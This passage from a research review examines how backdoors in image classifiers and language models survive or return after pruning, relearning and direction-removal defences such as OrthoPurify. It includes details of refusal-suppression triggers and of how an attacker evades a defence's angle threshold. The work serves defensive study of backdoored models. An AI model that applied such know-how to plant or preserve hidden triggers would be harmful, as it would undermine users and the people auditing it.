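Two of those six hardly recovered. The pruned BadNets model went from 0.60% to 3.60%, whereas Min and colleagues' pruned model had gone back to 100% with the same kind of network, poisoning rate and number of poisoned images. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points in the model that hardly recovered and by only 0.44 in Min and colleagues' model, so it may have removed neurons from the first that the second used to rebuild the backdoor. The sets of clean images may also have differed, since Zhu, Wei and colleagues say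 they added only 0.02% of the training data. That would be ten images, and the figure might be a mistake for the 2% in the original test.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did better still on BadNets, where attack success rose from 0.66% to 1.66% with no loss of clean accuracy. But on Tiny ImageNet, BadNets attack success returned to 91.50% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Whether pruning leaves enough behind for quick relearning seems to depend on the network and on how deep the pruning went.

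Correction with the real trigger did not always last either. With an attack that uses fake reflections, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.60% to 70.80% after retraining. This result is hard to interpret. Zhu, Wei and colleagues write that clean models resisted the retraining, but their tables include no never-poisoned control, and two pictures with a reflection might teach any network this particular trigger.

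They also computed the backdoor existence coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as complementary evidence. For some attacks, it did not indicate how easily the backdoor would come back. On BadNets, the coefficient was 0.62 after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 0.17 after SAU, which would mean that pruning had left more of the backdoor in place. But retraining brought attack success to only 3.60% in the pruned model, compared with 96.90% in the SAU model. The same reversal occurred on WaNet.

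Their own defence, BI-BAU, searches for altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but the model under repair still classifies correctly. A backdoored network and a clean one differ in the same way on images with the real trigger. BI-BAU then trains the model under repair on the altered images with their true labels. Penalties on the weights push the model away from its backdoored state while preserving what it needs for the ordinary task. After retraining, attack success averaged 12.48% on CIFAR-10, close to the 10.04% for correction with the real trigger, but clean accuracy had fallen by about six points. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success averaged 31.91%, and clean accuracy fell by more than eleven points. They used different settings for the attacks that are hardest to remove, which again assumes that the defender knows which kind of attack she faces.

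Zhu, Wei and colleagues define unlearning as complete when a purified model gives the same answers as a clean one on both clean and triggered images. A network can meet that definition and still fail the retuning test. If a defender removes a, b and d from the four-neuron network, the margin is −0.5 with or without the trigger, as in a network unaffected by the trigger. But c still responds to the trigger, so a small increase in its outgoing weight would restore the backdoor.

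### What relearning says about the pruned neurons

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images quickly relearn a backdoor after pruning, and concludes that pruning suppresses the backdoor without removing its underlying structure. This does not imply that the pruned neurons were never the cause.

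In the example, a and b cause the backdoor by every test except completeness. After the defender prunes them, the triggered margin is −0.3. Suppose the attacker now takes one training step on one triggered image, with the target label. An outgoing weight changes in proportion to the neuron's output, and its effect on the margin is again proportional to that output. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), and counting only the outgoing weights of c and d, the step raises the margin by about

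η × 0.574 × (5² + 1²)

Any learning rate η above about 0.02 restores the backdoor, and c supplies 25/26 of the gain. So the network relearns the backdoor almost at once, mostly through a neuron that had no part in the original. In a never-poisoned network, where neither c nor d responds to the trigger, the same step would leave both weights unchanged, and the earlier layers would first have to learn to detect the trigger. The retuning test measures this head start, which comes from neurons that still respond to the trigger, whether or not they ever influenced the answer.

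A suppressed backdoor can also score better on this test than a removed one. The network in which a and b are intact and c opposes them starts from a margin of −6.8, and relearning the backdoor in the same single step would need a learning rate of about 0.24, twelve times as high. A defender wants this resistance to relearning, but a researcher cannot conclude from it that the causes are gone.

A failed attempt to relearn a backdoor does not prove that pruning removed it. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) points out that examples of a class that a classifier has supposedly forgotten can remain clustered in its features. The study recovers the class by using the average features of a few examples to set weights in the final layer directly. General damage to a model can also look like resistance to relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the language models that relearned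 little included some whose general behaviour had collapsed. Similar damage may explain one of Zhu, Wei and colleagues' low figures. On Tiny ImageNet, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning kept a backdoor with image-specific triggers at 0.90% after retraining, but clean accuracy had dropped from 40.50% to 18.98%.

The choice of optimizer for retraining also matters. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), also on language models, reports that in one set of tests plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, but another common optimizer recovered something.

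Further training may restore a pruned neuron. Its weights can move away from zero unless the researcher holds them there, and the layers before it still supply the inputs it used to detect the trigger. If the relearned backdoor uses restored neurons, quick relearning would support the original localization.

In at least one case outside backdoors, relearning seems to have restored the model's old state rather than built a new one. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) made the language model Yi-6B forget some of its training data. The model's score on that data fell from 78.90 to 0, and its internal representations moved a distance of 31.66 from their original positions. A short relearning run brought the score back to 78.21 and the distance down to 1.04.

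A researcher could find out which of these happens in a pruned image network by retraining it twice, once with the pruned weights free to change and once with them fixed at zero. If the backdoor returned only in the first run, the network would have needed the pruned neurons to relearn it. If it returned in both, she could find the new route by ablating the second network's remaining neurons and testing it with the real trigger. She could then check whether the neurons on that route already responded to the trigger in the original backdoored model, as c does, and whether removing them along with the first set makes relearning the backdoor as slow as learning it in a never-poisoned control.

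## Pruning tests in language and vision-language models

A backdoor in an image classifier turns one label into another, but in a generative model it may change the tone of a whole answer or make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The model usually has these abilities already, so the backdoor only has to connect them to a trigger and may need few neurons of its own. Attack success is also harder to measure, because a person or, more often, another model has to judge each answer.

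### Are backdoors more localized than general ability?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *ToxScreen*. Their benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored versions of six language models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. Much as Liu and colleagues had about spare capacity, they reasoned that pretraining on varied data should spread general skills over many redundant components, whereas a short round of poisoned fine-tuning should create a small, separate circuit. Pruning should then destroy the backdoor before the general skills.

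The pruning tests used five strategies: removing attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. Each strategy was tested at removal rates of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25, measured general ability.

| Backdoor | Pruning | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | None | about 21% | about 0.6 |
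| Refusal suppression | 50% of attention heads | about 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of MLP layers | about 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of individual weights | about 2% | about 0.30 |
| Negative sentiment | None | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative sentiment | 50% of heads or MLP layers | about 26% | about 0.44 |
| Negative sentiment | 90% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for refusal suppression when they remove whole heads or layers, but fails for sentiment steering.

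The difference at 50% is smaller than this suggests. After head pruning, the refusal backdoor kept about 48% of its success rate and the sentiment backdoor about 57%, while both sets of models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. The MMLU percentages overstate how much general ability remained, because random guessing scores about 0.25. Measured above that baseline, the sentiment models kept (0.44 − 0.25)/(0.58 − 0.25), or 58%, of their ability, about the same share as their backdoor kept of its success rate.

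A refusal attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request, and some of these models comply even without the trigger. For the strongest refusal backdoor in each of the six models, the compliance rate without the trigger averaged 15.5% and reached 45% in Gemma-3-12B. The 21% average attack success before pruning includes weaker backdoors, so it may be only a few points above the rate without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues don't report untriggered rates after pruning. Some of the drop in attack success may come from pruned models losing the ability to write usable instructions.

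The rise in sentiment attacks at 90% has a similar problem. An MMLU score of 0.24 is no better than guessing, and a model this damaged might produce text that a judge calls strongly negative even without the trigger. The benchmark includes a never-poisoned control for every configuration, so pruning these controls and testing all the models without the trigger would show how much of either change comes from the backdoor.

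None of the five strategies is designed to find the backdoor, so the experiment tests whether general damage disables a backdoor before it disables the model's other abilities. A sentiment backdoor could depend on a dozen neurons and survive because pruning by weight size left those neurons in place.

Testing only the original trigger can also miss part of a language-model backdoor. On Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. Researchers who prune such a model should test related phrases before concluding that the backdoor is gone.

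### Pruning attention heads in a sentiment classifier

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove. The experiments used BERT, an older language model than the title suggests, to classify sentences as positive or negative. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other was a sentence rewritten in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

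They measured success by the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences that the model labels positive. Their gradient-based method scores each head by how strongly the loss on clean sentences depends on the head's key weights, which help determine which tokens it attends to. The method prunes the lowest-scoring heads, stopping before validation accuracy falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes the model. The other methods rank heads by variance or uncertainty, add penalties on the weights, or choose heads partly or wholly at random.

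| Method | Flip rate, sentence structure | Flip rate, style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning alone, higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient-based pruning with weight penalties | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.37% | 29.52% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.35% | 33.01% |
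| Several randomly pruned models combined | 37.54% | 32.31% |

The best pruning method left flip rates of 31.71% for the first trigger and 28.11% for the second, which are 76% and 79% of the rates after fine-tuning alone. Raising the learning rate without pruning did almost as well. The differences, 1.64 and 0.11 points, are smaller than the spread of nearly four points reported in the results for the higher learning rate.

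Some of the remaining flips may not come from the backdoor. A model with 92% clean accuracy mislabels some ordinary sentences, and a biblical paraphrase can obscure whether a reviewer liked a film. Chapagain and colleagues do not report how often a never-poisoned model makes these errors, so 31.71% is an upper limit on how often the surviving backdoor changed the model's answer when the first trigger was present.

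The comparison with randomly pruned models comes closest to testing specificity. Gradient-based pruning beat random pruning by 5.8 points on sentence structure, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered somewhat. On style, the gap was only 2.0 points. The comparison is rough because the random method combines several models.

Chapagain and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of clean sentences before and after pruning. They took the shift as a sign that pruning had removed the backdoor's representations, but the shift can't show this because clean sentences don't contain the trigger.

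### Tracing a backdoor to modules

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) tried to locate a backdoor in whole modules, meaning the attention and MLP blocks of each layer. They began with three-layer toy models trained on strings of positive and negative words. The models learned from poisoned examples to switch from positive to negative words after a trigger word. Lamparth and Reuel measured the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring candidates for the next word.

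Mean ablation replaces a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. Ablating any one of the three MLPs this way reduced the measure from 35% to zero in one model and from 23% to zero in another. Patching trigger-free activations into triggered runs removed almost all the negative words but seemed to disrupt the model too much to identify particular modules.

To check the result, they replaced an MLP with a much simpler function:

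f(h) = Σ σ_i (a_i · h) a_i

Here h is the state entering the module, each a_i is a main direction in which the module's outputs vary, and σ_i sets how strongly the replacement acts along that direction. In the simpler toy model, one direction was enough to restore the original 35%. Lamparth and Reuel had tuned σ to reproduce that figure, so the match alone is weak evidence. But when they replaced an attention module in the same way and varied its σ values, the backdoor barely changed, which makes it less likely that the method can create a backdoor in any module.

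The results were weaker in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model. Attack success was the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output, which was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered the probability with the trigger to 0.16, and ablating the layer 3 MLP lowered it to 0.13. If the two contributed separately, ablating both should have lowered it to about zero, but it only fell to 0.12. The two MLPs may be successive steps in one pathway, with the rest of the effect passing through another.

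Replacing both MLPs with two-direction functions brought attack success back up to 0.19, recovering 0.07 of the 0.17 lost. Putting similar functions into an unpoisoned GPT-2 produced a success rate of only 0.03, and also altering how the model represents the trigger words raised it to 0.06. These modules were partly necessary for the backdoor but far from sufficient.

Another experiment shows that where a backdoor ends up differs from where training could put it. Lamparth and Reuel poisoned new copies of GPT-2 with a single MLP's weights frozen. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 cut attack success to 0.14, and freezing the one in layer 16 or 22 cut it to 0.12, although no module after layer 8 had shown a significant role under mean ablation. They acknowledge that their results do not establish necessary and sufficient causes.

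Two later papers trace in more detail how a trigger changes a model's output. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used patching on models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in which a trigger switches the output language. The representation of the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, consistent with the early location in GPT-2. However, some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French and German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) replaced the trigger with neutral words that kept the model's behaviour coherent, avoiding the disruption that spoiled the toy patching experiment.

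A backdoor can also depend on several attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled individual heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by making them attend evenly to all earlier words. Disabling one head in a critical layer lowered attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. No single head accounted for the whole backdoor, so a complete explanation would have to include more than one.

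### When the cause is a direction

A layer with two neurons produces a pair of numbers, which is a point on a plane. Pruning a neuron removes one axis of that plane, but a network can also store information along a diagonal. Suppose neurons p and q both output 1 on clean images, and the ordinary task uses their sum. The backdoor uses their difference:

margin = −0.5 + p − q

The trigger raises p to 1.5 and lowers q to 0.5, so the margin goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Pruning p stops the backdoor but reduces the sum on clean images from 2 to 1. Pruning q is worse, because clean images then have a margin of 0.5 and get the attacker's label too. Replacing both outputs with their average removes only the difference between them, so the margin returns to −0.5 and the sum stays at 2.

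Trigger-activated change would correctly flag both neurons here, since each changes by 0.5. Pruning still fails because there is no neuron whose removal would eliminate the backdoor without harming the ordinary task.

*LLM Forensics* tested directions of this kind in the language-switching models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They looked for directions that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed those directions from triggered runs to test whether they were necessary, and added them to trigger-free runs to test whether they were sufficient.

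In layer 15 of the larger model, the best direction detected the French trigger perfectly. Removing the candidate directions lowered the rate of French answers by 79 percentage points, and adding one of them to English prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. These are the best results across several training runs and may come from different autoencoders. The most effective directions were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Directions in attention or MLP outputs often detected the trigger reliably but rarely controlled the answer.

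Directions can also correlate with a behavior without causing it. A different kind of autoencoder, trained on the same layer and the same data, also found a perfect detector. Removing its candidate directions lowered the rate of French answers by only 6 points, and adding one produced French 2% of the time. These directions behave like neuron c in the four-neuron example.

A defender who looks for a known refusal or sentiment direction could miss a backdoor, because the backdoor may use a different direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that the trigger's signal travels at right angles to the directions that normally represent language. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor's direction often differs from the one representing the behaviour it causes.

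### Removing directions from the weights

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* presents OrthoPurify, a defence that removes hijacked directions from models that caption images or answer questions about them. In the main tests, the attacker fine-tuned only the adapter, which converts image features into input for the language model, so that the model produced the phrase "you have been hacked lol" when a trigger appeared.

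The defender needs the original adapter weights from before fine-tuning, which are public for many models, and a few clean examples. She first subtracts the original weights from the backdoored ones:

ΔW = W_backdoored − W_original

A singular value decomposition then splits this update into a ranked list of input directions, each with the output it produces. To see which directions ordinary training would have used, she fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples and decomposes that update too. She compares the ten strongest directions of each update and marks those in the backdoored update that lie more than 50° from the clean ones. With the marked directions as the columns of D, she computes

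W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW D Dᵀ

The fine-tuned changes now ignore any part of the layer's input that lies along those directions. The original weights still respond to it.

OrthoPurify reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models (LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), two tasks and six attacks. On LLaVA captions, attack success after Adversarial Neuron Pruning ranged from 8.80% to 86.00%. On Qwen, every attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time after either Adversarial Neuron Pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning.

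The Qwen result is weak evidence against the claim that neurons cause the backdoor behavior. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did not change attack success on captions, to two decimal places, for any of the six attacks, so it may have missed the relevant neurons or pruned very few. Its disturbance limit was also 0.012, compared with 0.4 for Wu and Wang's image classifiers.

A better test includes a control missing from the main pruning experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Wu and Wang. The researchers chose directions from LLaVA's ten strongest in three ways and removed the same number each time. The table shows the attack success that remained after each removal.

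| Attack | Marked directions | Random directions, mean of five draws | Directions closest to clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 70.7% | 83.79% |
| Blended | 0% | 58.5% | 72.07% |
| WaNet | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA (image-specific hidden pattern) | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM (made for these models) | 0% | 60.0% | 93.36% |
| VLOOD (made for these models) | 0% | 42.7% | 4.49% |

This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. The marked directions were necessary for all six backdoors, and removing them harmed captions less than removing the directions closest to clean training. They were not sufficient, because attack success was low when the researchers kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the update. In the WaNet row, removing four directions used by ordinary training also stopped the backdoor, so those directions were necessary too.

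A direction can have a large angle without carrying a backdoor. OrthoPurify marked some directions in every never-poisoned model the researchers tested. Removing them lowered LLaVA's question-answering score from 71.03 to 66.93, although the other three scores rose.

An attacker can evade the 50° threshold too. When the researchers penalized the backdoored update for leaving the directions of clean training, the attack success rate stayed above 91% after the defence, over a range of penalties. Lowering the threshold to 20° removed these backdoors, but a defender would have to know to lower it.

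### Re-poisoning without a clean comparison

The researchers then fine-tuned the defended LLaVA models further on 10 to 500 examples poisoned with BadNets and TrojVLM. Attack success became high again with as few as 50 examples in models defended by fine-pruning or channel Lipschitz pruning, but rose much more slowly in models defended by OrthoPurify. They infer that OrthoPurify, unlike pruning, forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

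The comparison included an undefended model but, unlike the retuning test on image classifiers, no model that had never been poisoned. The original attacks used 300 poisoned examples, but that number was the attacker's choice rather than the minimum the model needed. A clean adapter might also learn the phrase from 50. If so, the pruned models had no advantage over a clean one, and OrthoPurify made its models unusually resistant to learning the phrase.

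If a clean model learned the backdoor as slowly as OrthoPurify's model, that would support the claim that the backdoor has to be rebuilt from scratch. If the clean model learned it even more slowly, OrthoPurify would have left behind something that helps the model relearn it. The researchers already had clean fine-tuned LLaVA models from their safety tests, so adding the clean model's learning curve would have taken little extra work.

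Channel Lipschitz pruning left attack success rates of 59.77% for BadNets and 50.59% for TrojVLM, so part of the recovery after re-poisoning was backdoor behavior that pruning had never removed. Fine-pruning is a fairer example of relearning because it left rates of only 0.59% and 3.71%.

The study also measured how much of the update's squared size along the marked directions remained after each defence. At least 93% remained after every older defence, and at most 17% after OrthoPurify. Fine-pruning therefore blocked the BadNets trigger while leaving almost all of this part of the update in place. That would explain quick relearning, though OrthoPurify's projection is designed to produce a low figure.

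### Neurons, directions and sets of modules

The strongest case that localized neurons cause backdoor behaviour in language models comes from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DeCNIP, searches for words that act like a trigger, identifies the neurons most closely tied to the resulting behaviour, and prunes them. Across six language models, DeCNIP lowered attack success by more than 95% of its original value while intervening on only 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance.

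Pruning so few neurons is unlikely to stop the attack by chance. A more serious possibility is that these neurons help the model comply with harmful requests in general. Removing them would then stop the attack without breaking the link from the trigger, and ordinary benchmarks might not reveal the difference. A researcher could check by bypassing the pruned model's refusals another way and seeing whether it still answers harmful requests.

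DeCNIP's result is consistent with the evidence that backdoors are encoded as directions. Each neuron is a direction along one axis of its layer's activation space, so pruning works well when the backdoor's direction mostly involves a few neurons. When the direction is spread across many neurons, as in the example with p and q, pruning them also removes ordinary abilities.

Modules and directions can also describe the same mechanism at different scales. *SafeSeek* (2026) summarizes a method by Yu and colleagues that scores attention heads by the effect of ablating them, then combines the important heads into a single backdoor vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. The heads produce the signal that later layers receive as this vector.

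A layer has a fixed number of neurons but unlimited directions, so a researcher who searches using the trigger is more likely to find a direction than a neuron whose removal stops the backdoor by chance. She needs random directions as a control and new prompts for the final test. To decide between neurons and directions, she could remove neurons from one copy of a backdoored model and directions from another until both have lost the same amount of ordinary ability, then compare how often the trigger still works.
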